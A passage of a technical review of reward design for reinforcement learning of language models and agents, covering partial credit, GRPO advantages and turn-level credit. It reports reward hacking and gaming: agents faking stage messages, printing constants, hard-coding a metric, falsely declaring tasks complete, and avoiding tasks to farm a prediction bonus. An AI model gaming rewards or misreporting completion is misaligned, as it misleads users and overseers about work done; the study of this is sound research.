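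Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in 392 problems where no attempt in the group was fully correct. They used another language model to separate programs that needed a small fix from programs that took the wrong approach. In 57.4% of the problems, the reward made at least one program with the wrong approach more likely and at least one fixable program less likely. They also found that a single training update barely changed the probability of a known correct solution when the group contained no correct program.

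When most of a problem's tests are easy, the pass fraction can also favour a program that fails every hard test over one that passes them all. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the TACO training set using Qwen3-8B. For 53% of the problems, over 80% of the model's programs already passed more than nine in ten of the tests. Suppose that a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones. A program that passes only the easy tests earns 0.9, while one that passes both hard tests but fails four easy ones earns 0.8.

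Wang and colleagues found that the plain pass fraction could do worse than a binary reward, but they did not abandon partial credit. They gave each test a weight of roughly

e^(−αρ) / (number of tests with a similar ρ)

where ρ is the share of the model's current programs that pass the test and α controls how strongly the weight favours hard tests. The division stops a large number of easy tests from dominating the score. They combined this with a binary reward for passing everything, and the result beat the methods they compared it with by up to 8.83 percentage points. Partial credit for tests can therefore help, but the gain came from changing what it paid for as well as from having more of it.

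### Credit for reaching the next stage

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) used partial credit for longer programs. Their agent had to load a dataset, train a machine-learning model on it and write predictions to a file. The tasks came from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. If the program produced a valid file, its reward was the competition score, which generally lay between −1 and 1. If a lower score was better, they reversed its sign.

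With this reward alone, a program that failed to load the data received the same reward as one that did everything correctly but saved the file in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues therefore had the program print a message after each stage, such as "loaded data" or "trained model". A program that failed completely received −10, and each expected message in its output added 0.1. With seven possible messages, a program without a valid file could receive at most −9.3.

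A second copy of the original language model, Qwen2.5-3B, added these messages to the agent's program before it ran. This copy received no training and was told to place each message only after the program had performed the operation. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent that inserted its own messages would have an incentive to print them without doing the work.

Their arrangement makes this kind of cheating less likely but does not rule it out. The scoring program searches the output for certain phrases, and the paper describes no filter for phrases that the agent prints itself. An agent that wrote a line printing "loaded data" could apparently earn the credit without loading anything. Its basic instructions do not mention the phrases, but it could see them in the output of earlier programs. About half of its prompts were requests to improve an earlier program, and Yang and colleagues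 say these included that program's output.

Early in training, faking the messages could even score higher on average than an honest attempt. If an honest failure earned no credit and a valid file scored 0, printing all seven messages would score higher whenever the chance of producing a valid file was below 7%. The researchers chose 12 tasks on which the untrained model produced a valid solution at least once in a batch of 128 attempts, so the chance could initially have been under 1%. In practice, honest failures also earned credit for the stages they completed, which reduced the advantage of faking.

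The results suggest that the agent did not settle for printing messages. Yang and colleagues compared training with and without partial credit on three example tasks, and left the credit out of the scores they plotted. Average scores rose faster with partial credit. Without it, they more often saw runs that never produced a valid solution, including one on a task about plant diseases.

The method also included other changes, such as giving more weight to programs that took longer to run. Across the 12 tasks, the trained agent beat a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 22% on average. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the agent was trained with the whole method and the larger model received no training on the tasks.

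The agent also found a shortcut when only the final score counted. In one task, it had to pick out the words in a tweet that expressed a given sentiment. It skipped machine learning, wrote the competition's own similarity measure into its program and searched the test tweets for the phrase that scored best. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of feedback for earlier stages. Loading the training data was difficult and earned no reward by itself, so the agent learned to skip it.

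### Credit for printing something

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, gave partial credit that was closer to the 0.2 for a clean run. They had noticed that about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing. Some of these read the input and calculated a result but left out the command to print it. A binary reward treats that small omission like a program that cannot run at all, so they scored programs in stages:

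| What the program does | Score for function |
|---|---|
| Contains a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4k/T |

This score made up 60% of the total reward. The other 40% came from an automatic check for insecure code.

Printing a constant is rewarded even more here. A program that only prints "0" earns 0.6 for function, and its total reward is 0.76 out of 1 if the security check finds no fault. Suppose again that an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, crashes with probability x, and otherwise prints something but passes no tests. A crash now earns 0.2 for valid syntax, so printing a constant is the better choice whenever p is below x. With p = 0.1 and x = 0.6, the honest attempt earns 0.40 for function on average, compared with 0.6 for the constant.

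Sijwali and Saha tested their models on only 20 problems. Before reinforcement learning, 45% of the programs had valid syntax and none passed any test. After two phases of training, 60% had valid syntax and one program passed at least one test. Two other trained versions produced valid syntax less often than the starting model, in 15% and 25% of programs.

This is very weak evidence that partial credit helped. The improvement in syntax amounts to three programs, and the paper has no comparison run with a binary reward, which it lists as a next step. The reported average reward of 0.41 is also puzzling, because the staged rule would give at least 0.47 if 60% of programs had valid syntax and all passed the security check. The reported figure seems to come from a different calculation.

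The measurements could not have revealed the behaviour seen in Lua either. A program that prints "0" has valid syntax, and it passes a test whenever the right answer is 0. A model that had learned to give up could therefore improve on both measures.

### What separates the successes from the failure

The rewards differ most clearly in how much credit they give a program that doesn't attempt the problem. In the table, this program is assumed to print only "0", which is not the answer to any test.

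| Source of the reward | Program that prints "0" | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, with partial credit | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sijwali and Saha, function only | 0.6 | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | −10, the lowest partial score | Competition score, generally −1 to 1 |
| Li and colleagues, pass fraction | 0 | 1 |
| Luo and colleagues | 0 | 1 |

In the Lua experiment, any program that ran qualified for partial credit, whatever the problem asked. Even a program that only printed a constant qualified, though it contained nothing that helps solve a contest problem. The machine-learning agent, by contrast, normally had to do part of the task, because its program could not train a model without first loading data. The messages represented work that a complete solution also needed.

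The machine-learning agent's partial credit was also small compared with the reward for finishing. All seven messages together added 0.7, and then producing a valid file with a score of 0 added another 9.3. On the chosen tasks, the untrained model could already produce some valid files, and any valid file in a batch earned far more reward than every unfinished program. The Lua model had to learn from many separate problems, and on those it could not yet solve, a program that ran without errors was the best result in the group.

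Sijwali and Saha's reward has none of these protections. It may have done better because the starting model was weaker and still had to learn valid syntax, or by chance, since the test had only 20 problems. The experiment does not show that a model can train on such a reward for long without learning to print a constant.

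## Half marks for meeting one of two instructions

The Lua models earned partial credit without attempting the problem, but partial credit can also hinder learning when a model must do real work to earn it. Suppose a prompt contains one easy and one hard instruction, and the model earns half marks for following either. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that the model can learn to follow the easy instruction perfectly and training can then stall, even though following both would earn twice as much.

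### How a common answer outgrows a better one

Their theory describes a policy much simpler than a language model. It receives the same prompt every time and picks one complete answer from a fixed list. Each answer has a number called a logit, which training changes, and the policy picks the answer with probability proportional to e^logit.

In the basic version, changing one answer's logit has no direct effect on another's, and each logit follows a simple rule:

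growth rate of an answer's logit = the answer's probability × its advantage

The advantage here is the answer's reward minus the policy's current average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The answer's probability matters because the policy learns from the answers it gives, so a rare answer contributes little to each update.

The table applies the rule to an example. The rewards come from Shang and colleagues' simulations, and the starting probabilities are only an illustration.

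| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Growth rate of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 0.0144 |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.372 |
| Three others, each | −1 | 0.23 | −0.56 | −0.129 |

The average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.8 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.44, so both the best and the middling answer are well above average. But the middling answer is 30 times as common, and its logit grows about 26 times as fast.

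The best answer becomes less likely at first. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an answer gains probability only if its logit grows faster than the average growth rate of all the answers' logits, weighted by probability. In this example, that average is 0.023, while the best answer's logit grows at only 0.0144.

The middling answer keeps gaining probability until the policy's average reward is close to 0.8. Suppose that by then the best answer's probability has fallen to 0.001 and the middling answer has all the rest. The best answer's advantage is now 0.2, and its logit grows at a rate of 0.0002, about 70 times more slowly than at the start.

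Suppose the designer gives the middling answer −1 as well. The average reward starts at −0.98, and only the best answer is above it. Its logit grows at 0.0198 while all the others shrink. The policy reaches the best answer sooner because the designer undervalued the middling one. The paper's title refers to this kind of beneficial error.

### What the theorem proves

Shang and colleagues' main theorem compares two training runs that start from the same policy. The middling answer earns its middling reward in one run and the lowest reward of any answer in the other. Both runs continue until the policy's true average reward is within a chosen distance of the maximum. For any length of time T, the run with the middling reward takes at least T longer if the best answer's starting probability p is small enough.

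The proof follows the example. When the middling answer gets the middling reward, its logit grows so much faster than the best answer's that the best answer keeps losing probability until the middling one has almost all of it. Training then nearly stops, because the middling answer earns almost exactly the average reward, so its advantage is close to zero, and every other answer is too rare to have much effect. Escaping takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13). When the middling answer gets the lowest reward instead, its advantage is never positive, and the policy moves straight to the best answer in time at most on the order of p^(−1).

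As p shrinks, the difference between these two times grows without limit, but their ratio grows only as p^(−1/13). Constants aside, lowering p from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the guaranteed ratio. The actual slowdown can be larger, since these are only bounds.

The theorem rests on several simplifications:

- The policy is a list of answers with logits, not a neural network.
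- There is a single prompt.
- Training uses the exact average over all possible answers, not a sample of them, and moves in infinitely small steps.
- Changing one answer's logit does not directly change another's.

The theorem also covers only a narrow range of starting conditions. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad answers must have a combined probability of 4% to 8%, and the best answer must start below about one in a million. The example above is far outside that range, and so are Shang and colleagues' simulations, in which the middling answer starts at 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy still stalled on the middling answer, and for longer when the best answer was rarer. The same happened when they trained on sampled answers. The attraction to middling answers therefore seems to be much more common than the theorem guarantees.

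Using exact averages favours the run without partial credit, because even an answer with a probability of one in a million contributes to every update. In real training, the model would probably never produce that answer, so every group would be an all-fail group.

Shang and colleagues also relax the assumption that answers don't affect each other. If raising the middling answer's logit lowers the best one's, the stall lasts longer, and from some starting points the policy never escapes it. If raising one also raises the other, a middling reward need not do harm. When the two answers are similar enough, the policy never reaches the best one without credit for the middling one. This could matter for the alarm task, where an agent that changes two of the three alarms has done most of what a successful agent does.

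### Six pairs of instructions

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on language models by adding the same two instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. The instructions came from IFBench, a benchmark introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), and a program can check whether an answer obeys them. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other was binary.

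They trained three small models with GRPO for 1,000 steps. For each model, they report one pair of instructions where the model initially followed one noticeably more often than the other, and one pair where the initial rates were similar.

| Model | Unequal pair: half marks stalled | Similar pair: both rewards worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Start with a verb; begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet | Include exactly 13 numbers; write each word on a new line |
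| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Use at least 5 pronouns; begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | Start with a verb; use at least 5 pronouns |
| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | Use at least 5 pronouns; make each sentence exactly 5 words longer than the one before | Nest quotations three deep; use no word more than 10 times |

With half marks, the models learned only the easier instruction of each unequal pair. With the binary reward, they could learn both.

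A hypothetical example shows how this happens in GRPO. Shang and colleagues sampled 96 answers per prompt from Qwen3-1.7B. Suppose 60 of them follow only the easy instruction, 35 follow neither and one follows both. Under half marks, the fully correct answer gets an advantage of +2.71 and each half-correct answer gets +0.71, but the combined advantage of the 60 half-correct answers is about 16 times that of the fully correct one. Under the binary reward, the fully correct answer gets +9.75 and each of the others gets −0.10.

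The binary reward works only if the model produces an answer that follows both instructions. In the main experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, it taught both instructions in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest. Even runs with the same random seed could end differently because of small variations in GPU arithmetic. Each training step used 1,536 answers to 16 prompts. If one answer in 10,000 were fully correct, only about one step in seven would include any, so early luck could matter a lot. A developer facing an unequal pair may therefore have to choose between a reward that reliably teaches one instruction and a reward with about an even chance of teaching both or neither.

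Unequal starting rates don't always cause a stall. In an appendix, Shang and colleagues report two more unequal pairs for Qwen3-1.7B, and the model quickly learned to follow both instructions in each pair when trained with half marks. In one pair, the model had to use every standard punctuation mark and mention at least seven names from a list, and the binary reward worked too. In the other, it had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. The binary reward failed on this pair, probably because the model almost never followed both instructions at the start of training.

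"Start with a verb" appears both in a pair where half marks stalled and in one where only half marks worked, so the difference must come from the other instruction. Printing six fixed numbers is probably much easier to learn than keeping a whole answer in alphabetical order, but you can't tell that from the starting rates.

These experiments are good evidence that half marks can cause a stall, because each comparison changes only the reward. They can't show how often it happens, because Shang and colleagues tried several pairs per model and chose representative ones to report, without saying how many they tried.

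### Why this is not reward hacking

This reward ranks the answers correctly, unlike in reward hacking, where a bad answer scores at least as well as a good one and further training can make the model worse. Following both instructions earns 1 and following one earns 0.5, so the best policy is the same as under the binary reward, but training fails to reach it in a reasonable time. Searching the reward for loopholes would therefore not reveal the problem, and proving that the best policy is unchanged would not help either. The Lua models that printed a constant probably had the same problem, since a correct program still earned five times as much.

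This failure also differs from that of the agent that stops early because changing the last alarm is risky. That agent gets more reward on average by stopping, whereas a model stuck on the easy instruction would get more if it learned the hard one.

Instruction checks can also lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to satisfy the checks with worse answers. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports the effects of training Qwen3-1.7B on such checks. On IFBench, its instruction-following score rose from 22.22 to 41.44, but the quality of its answers fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and their average length from 485 to 152. Adding a bonus for answers to which the original model assigns neither too low nor too high a probability kept quality at 4.01, but the instruction-following score reached only 28.78.

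In Shang and colleagues' experiment, the binary reward succeeded as measured by how often the models followed the two instructions. They did not measure whether the answers still addressed the original prompt, so a model that learned to put its words in alphabetical order may have written nonsense.

### Larger sets of instructions

Real prompts often contain more than two requirements. At Meta, He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, had experts write prompts with an average of six to ten criteria each, depending on the type of prompt. A language model judges whether an answer meets each one. They compared three training rewards and measured how often the trained model met every criterion:

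| Training reward | Score on AdvancedIF |
|---|---|
| 1 for meeting every criterion, otherwise 0 | 58.1 |
| Equal mix of the two rewards | 55.7 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 53.6 |

The 4.5-point gap is substantial, given that the full training method improved on the starting model by 6.7 points. The ranking is what we would expect if partial credit drew the model toward middling answers, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it neglected the harder criteria. The benchmark also gives no partial credit, so the binary reward trained the model on exactly what the benchmark measures.

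*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found the opposite with Qwen2.5-7B. A reward of 0 or 1 for the outcome left most groups without a useful signal, while adding up credit for separate criteria gave the best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The judge also had more to assess with separate criteria than with a single verdict, so the gain may not come from partial credit alone.

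When success is extremely rare, neither a binary reward nor partial credit may be enough by itself. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied programming tasks on which the model never wrote a fully correct program in a whole batch of attempts. The model learned nothing from the binary reward. With credit for each test passed, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs were fully correct. Training worked when it started with credit for each test and then switched to the binary reward. The partial credit made correct programs just common enough for the binary reward to reinforce them, and the switch removed the incentive to settle for passing only some of the tests.

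Li and colleagues saw no clear gain from a similar switch, probably because their models could already solve many of the problems without a warm-up.

The number of criteria may explain why developers still disagree about partial credit. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe with two to six constraints per prompt, rewards only answers that meet all of them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) has 10 to 40 criteria per task and rewards the fraction met. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of 4 criteria in 66% of answers but all of 40 in only 1.5%. The number of criteria can't be the whole explanation, though, because *MDP-GRPO* (2026) uses the fraction as its standard reward for prompts with several constraints that a program can check.

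### Changing what a half-right answer earns

A designer can also keep partial credit but make it smaller. *COBALT* (2026) trains models to improve a program over several turns. In preliminary studies, a reward equal to the share of tests passed taught the models to keep producing partly correct programs. The developers replaced it with a stepped reward: 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for passing none. They give no figures for the preliminary studies, but the change would help in the group of 96 answers above. Lowering the half marks from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the combined advantage of the half-correct answers from 16 times that of the correct one to 4.5 times, which weakens the pull towards them but does not remove it.

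*ScopeIF* (2026) instead adds credit for coming close to meeting a constraint. With two constraints, an answer that meets one earns at least 0.5, and the reward rises towards 1 as the answer gets closer to meeting the other. The total credit for near misses never exceeds the credit for fully meeting one more constraint. This raises the reward for half-right answers, but it also gives higher rewards to those that come closer to meeting the second constraint, so a model that has mastered the easy instruction can still earn more by improving on the hard one. Under Shang and colleagues' half marks, every answer that follows only the easy instruction earns exactly 0.5, so the reward doesn't guide the model towards following the hard one.

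Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, change the prompt instead of the reward. They argue that averaging over constraints can teach a model to neglect some of them, because two answers that fail in different ways can earn the same reward. Their method samples six answers to each prompt and selects two that failed. For each of the two, it removes the instructions the answer broke and trains on the shortened prompt, counting the answer as a success. The original prompt stays in the training data, where the same answer still earns 0.

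An answer that starts with a verb but ignores alphabetical order would therefore become more likely when a user asks only for a verb, but it would receive no reward when the user asks for both. Zhang and colleagues report that their method, which uses only a binary reward, outperformed the methods they compared it with. When one instruction is this much easier than the other, however, almost every replayed answer would be another example of starting with a verb, and the model would still have to produce alphabetical order by chance.

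## Credit for each verified step in simulated phone apps

An agent works in turns, calling a tool and reading the result before deciding what to do next, so a designer can give partial credit to the particular turn that made progress instead of only scoring the whole attempt. Ma and colleagues' training method, ProCredit, does this by rerunning a task's checks after every turn. Their agents finished more tasks than agents that received the same partial credit as part of a single score.

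### How ProCredit divides the credit

Let Φ_t be progress after turn t, the share of checks that pass at that point. The reward for the turn is

r_t = c(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

The constant c sets the value of partial work, and Ma and colleagues use c = 0.5. A turn that only looks something up earns nothing, and a turn that breaks a check which had passed earns a negative reward. Adding these rewards to the binary outcome reward R gives the score of an attempt with T turns:

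S = R + c(Φ_T − Φ_0)

The middle terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, but here the agent keeps its final potential when it stops. Progress counts only the checks that fail before the agent acts, so Φ_0 is 0. Checks that already pass, such as those for unwanted changes to other records, affect R but not progress. A complete attempt at the alarm task therefore scores 1.5, and attempt B, which gets two of the three alarms right, scores 0.333.

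ProCredit then adds two advantages together. For the first, it puts S in place of R in the GRPO formula, which gives every turn of an attempt the same value. For the second, it computes a return for each turn, equal to the outcome reward plus the progress rewards from that turn onwards:

G_t = R + c(Φ_T − Φ_{t−1})

It subtracts the average return over all turns of all attempts at the task and does not divide by a standard deviation, so a turn that makes progress gets exactly as much extra credit over the next turn as the reward it earned.

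### The alarm task, turn by turn

The table shows Ma and colleagues' calculation for a group of three attempts, A, B and C. The advantage is the sum of the two parts.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Progress afterwards | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the alarm list | 0 | 0 | −1.44 |
| A | Declares completion | 0 | 0 | −1.44 |
| B | Reads the alarm list | 0 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
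| B | Sets the wake-up alarm | 1/3 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| B | Switches off Gym | 2/3 | 0.17 | −0.85 |
| B | Declares completion | 2/3 | 0 | −1.02 |
| C | Reads the alarm list | 0 | 1.50 | +1.96 |
| C | Sets the wake-up alarm | 1/3 | 1.50 | +1.96 |
| C | Switches off Gym | 2/3 | 1.33 | +1.80 |
| C | Switches off Work | 1 | 1.17 | +1.63 |
| C | Declares completion | 1 | 1.00 | +1.46 |

In attempts B and C, the agent switches off the Gym alarm. It then declares completion in B and gets −1.02, while in C it also switches off the Work alarm and gets +1.63. Training on this group makes the agent less likely to stop with one alarm still on.

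However, ProCredit has no special penalty for a false completion claim. The true claim at the end of attempt C also gets the lowest credit in its attempt, because by then the agent has no progress left to make. The claim in attempt B gets negative credit mainly because another attempt in the group succeeded.

The result changes when every attempt in the group fails. Suppose two agents read the list and declare completion, a third sets the wake-up alarm first, and the fourth makes attempt B. With GRPO's standard deviation computed over all four, attempt B's turns get +1.73, +1.73, +1.57 and +1.40, the last of which is for the false completion claim. Without the turn-level term, that claim would have received +1.51, so crediting each turn weakens the reinforcement for stopping there but does not reverse it. The group contains no example of what else the agent could have done at that point.

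### Training on AppWorld

AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, which an agent operates through 457 functions. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026), which trains on the benchmark, describes 750 tasks built from 250 scenarios, with tests that check the resulting application data.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 of these tasks for 50 steps, with eight attempts per task and at most 50 turns per attempt. They repeated each run three times. One test set has 168 tasks, and the other has 417, some of which involve applications absent from training.

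The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed under three rewards. In the middle column, every attempt gets the score S, but GRPO spreads the credit evenly over the attempt's turns.

| Test set and model | Binary reward | Final progress added to the score | Progress credited to each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 tasks, 4B | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 168 tasks, 9B | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 168 tasks, 35B | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
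| 417 tasks, 4B | 46.5 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| 417 tasks, 9B | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| 417 tasks, 35B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

Adding final progress to the score raised completion in four comparisons and lowered it in two. None of these changes exceeded two points, and repeated runs of the same method often differed by more than that. Pu and colleagues' single run on AppWorld also showed no benefit from partial credit at the end of an attempt.

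Assigning credit to the turn that made progress did better than both alternatives in all six comparisons. The last two columns use the same score for any given attempt, so the difference between them comes from where the credit goes. This difference is clearest for the smallest model. The largest model completed 78.5% of the 168 tasks when trained using RLOO with a binary reward, practically the same as with ProCredit.

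Ma and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to larger models failing less often, which leaves less missing information for partial credit to supply. Partial credit also could not help every group in which all attempts failed, because only 55% of those groups at 4B and 39% at 9B contained attempts with different progress.

Success rates were similar under all three rewards on the training tasks but differed on tasks held back from training. On the development tasks, the 4B model reached 70.4% with credit for each turn and 64.6% with progress in the score alone. ProCredit therefore seems to help the agent with new tasks more than it speeds up learning on the training tasks.

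A second test used ToolSandbox, a set of conversational tasks with milestones. ProCredit beat GRPO there by 2.4 to 3.6 points, but with only 21 test tasks, each gap amounts to less than one task. Ma and colleagues' agents finished more often, but the paper doesn't report how many of the remaining failures ended in false completion claims, so those failures could still look like attempt B.

### Look-ups that earn no progress

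*Coverage, Not Targeting* reports what seems to be the opposite result on customer-service tasks. Concentrating an attempt's advantage on the turns that made progress, instead of spreading it over every turn, lowered task success by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Concentrating the same credit on random turns did about as much harm.

This is because, in 98% of attempts at those tasks, all the recorded progress came from the single turn in which the agent wrote its changes to the database. Success required five to eight tool calls in sequence, most of them look-ups. For example, the agent had to find an order before exchanging it, but finding it earned no credit.

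ProCredit avoids this because a turn's return includes all later progress. In attempt C, reading the alarm list gets the same advantage as setting the first alarm. *Coverage, Not Targeting* also tested a return of this kind on a second benchmark, where it performed about as well as spreading credit over every turn. That paper measured the effect of one policy update, whereas Ma and colleagues trained for 50 steps. The two papers' benchmarks also differ in how many turns change a check's result. If every check passes on the last turn, ProCredit gives all turns of an attempt the same credit and has no benefit over an ordinary score.

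### How a discount shortens attempts

Ma and colleagues do not discount rewards for delay. In their comparison runs, a discount of 5% per turn shortened attempts but also led the agents to complete fewer tasks. The table groups the 168 test tasks by difficulty, judged by how often agents trained with ordinary GRPO completed them.

| Model and difficulty | Turns, no discount | Turns, with discount | Success, no discount | Success, with discount |
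|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

At 9B, success on hard tasks fell by half. The loss on medium tasks was larger in percentage points, and even easy tasks suffered.

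This happens because the discount reduces the credit for earlier turns with every extra turn, whatever the agent does in it. Suppose an attempt succeeds after 24 turns. With the discount, the first turn gets 0.95²³, or 31%, of the outcome reward. If the agent takes 31 turns, perhaps because it checks its work, the first turn gets only 21%. Without a discount, the first turn gets the full reward in both cases.

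The discount matters most when all eight attempts at a task succeed. Their scores are equal, so the first part of ProCredit's advantage is zero and only the returns distinguish them. With the discount, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of such groups. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts without the discount, the figure was 5% to 16%.

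An agent can therefore learn to hurry on tasks it already completes and carry the habit to harder ones. Ma and colleagues tested applying the discount only to groups in which every attempt succeeded. With the 9B model, attempts at hard tasks shortened from 31.2 to 28.1 turns and their success rate fell from 19.4% to 15.4%, about halfway to the result of discounting every group. The change made almost no difference with the 4B model.

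The agents trained with the discount probably also falsely claimed completion more often. An attempt normally ends when the agent declares completion or uses up its 50 turns, so more failures and fewer turns together suggest that more agents declared completion too soon. Partial credit does not explain this, because the discount shrinks the binary part of the reward in the same way.

The main training run of *T1* gave undiscounted credit for each passing check, and the average number of turns per attempt rose from about 10 to 21 before levelling off. The trained agent still struggled to decide when to stop. On six test tasks it did not solve, it took between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time.

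### The exchange rate between finishing and partial work

Ma and colleagues prove two properties of the score S. One is that a successful attempt always scores higher than a failed attempt at the same task. A success scores 1 + c and a failure scores at most c, so the gap is at least 1 whatever the value of c.

Developers don't always reward complete attempts more than partial ones. In one of the training environments of *Maco-RL* (2026), an attempt with a task score of at least 0.70 gets a base reward of 1, the same as a perfect attempt, so the agent can't increase its base reward by completing the rest of the task.

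The other property concerns the best policy. If some policy can finish the task with certainty, then the policies with the highest average S are exactly those that always finish. To see why, write the average score as

average S = chance of success + c × average final progress

The chance of success and the average progress are both at most 1, and they reach 1 only when the agent always succeeds. Ma and colleagues argue that AppWorld meets the condition because its applications behave predictably and every task has a reference solution.

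A perfect policy exists, but the model may not be able to find it. During training, the algorithm compares the current model's attempts, and most of those fail on the hard tasks. Among imperfect policies, the one with the highest score may not be the one that finishes tasks most often.

Suppose that a safe policy always passes two thirds of the checks and never finishes. A risky policy finishes 20% of the time and otherwise passes no checks. With c = 0.5, their average scores are:

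- Safe: 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.333
- Risky: 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.30

The safe policy scores higher, even though all its attempts fail. If the risky policy finishes with probability p, the two policies score equally when 1.5p = 0.333, or p = 0.222. When p is lower than that, a policy that never finishes scores higher than one that sometimes does.

The constant c acts as an exchange rate. At c = 0.5, the agent gains by giving up one percentage point of success whenever this raises average progress by more than two points. For the same two policies, the break-even chance is (2c/3) / (1 + c):

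| Score | Safe policy's average | Break-even chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward + 0.1 × progress | 0.067 | 6.1% |
| Binary reward + 0.5 × progress | 0.333 | 22.2% |
| Binary reward + progress | 0.667 | 33.3% |
| Progress alone | 0.667 | 66.7% |

The example depends on the risky policy losing all credit when it fails. If it still passed two thirds of the checks after a failure, any chance of finishing would make it the better choice. So the danger is greatest where the last step can undo earlier work, or where the way to a complete result differs from the easiest way to a partial one.

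### Why a small bonus can still dominate

Making c small, as the table suggests, has no effect in a group where every attempt fails, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels c. The same division cancelled the size of the credit for programs that merely ran. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much harm a small bonus can do because of this cancellation.

Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. Before each step, the agent predicted features of what it would see next, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction. The agent received 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step, compared with 10 for finishing the task. Gains and losses in accuracy cancel here too, so these rewards could change the total for an attempt by at most 0.1.

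The agents nevertheless learned to predict perfectly and stopped finishing tasks. They spent all 50 steps of an attempt in familiar, predictable situations. Final success was still 0% or 1% after the bonus was cut to 0.03 or 0.01. When Wang left out the division by the standard deviation, success returned to 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of ordinary GRPO without a bonus. The same change without any bonus gave 52.6%, so the prediction bonus had not improved success.

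Ma and colleagues point out that an agent must change the environment to earn their progress reward and cannot earn it by improving its own predictions. This makes ProCredit much harder to exploit. But ProCredit still divides the first part of its advantage by the standard deviation, so a small c gives less protection than one would expect from the average scores.

With c = 0.05, the risky policy has a much higher average score than the safe one, 0.21 against 0.033. But if each group contains four attempts from each policy, no risky attempt succeeds in 41% of groups, and GRPO then gives each safe attempt an advantage of +1 and each risky one −1. Averaged over all possible groups, safe attempts still get +0.17 and risky ones −0.17, so GRPO favours the safe policy, even though it never finishes.

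ProCredit's turn-level term has the opposite effect, but on the first turn it offsets only about half of the difference. Leaving out the division or using a binary reward would restore the preference for the risky policy.

### Points along a chain of reasoning

ProCredit needs checks that a program can rerun at any time. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, apply a similar idea to long mathematical reasoning, where usually only the final answer has such a check. They take a list of intermediate results from one reference solution to each problem and reward the model for each new result it reaches.

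A model may find a shorter route that makes some of those results unnecessary. Suppose the reference solution has ten points, including the answer. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer and reaches only three points would earn 3, less than the 9 earned by a model that reaches every point except the answer. Fu and colleagues therefore count a point as reached once the model has reached everything that depends on it, so reaching the answer counts as reaching all ten points. AppWorld's checks don't need this correction, because an attempt succeeds only if they all pass.

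With this correction, the best policies are the same as under a binary reward, provided that some policy reaches the answer with certainty. Ma and colleagues' result depends on the same condition, so neither result covers cases where no policy can do so.

Fu and colleagues also analyse how quickly each reward lets a model learn. Their measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update compared with its random variation between attempts. Suppose a problem has n points, and the model reaches each with probability p once it has reached those that come before. Apart from constants and some technical conditions, the ratios are:

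- Binary reward: p^(n/2)
- Share of points reached, paid at the end: 1/√n
- Credit for each turn: the average number of points reached, divided by the standard deviation of that number

With p = 0.8, lengthening a problem from 20 to 40 points lowers the first ratio from 0.107 to 0.012 and the second only from 0.22 to 0.16. The number of attempts needed to average out the noise is proportional to the inverse square of the ratio. Again ignoring constants, it rises from roughly 87 to 7,500 for the binary reward but only doubles for credit at the end. If the points don't depend on each other, the third ratio improves as the problem gets longer.

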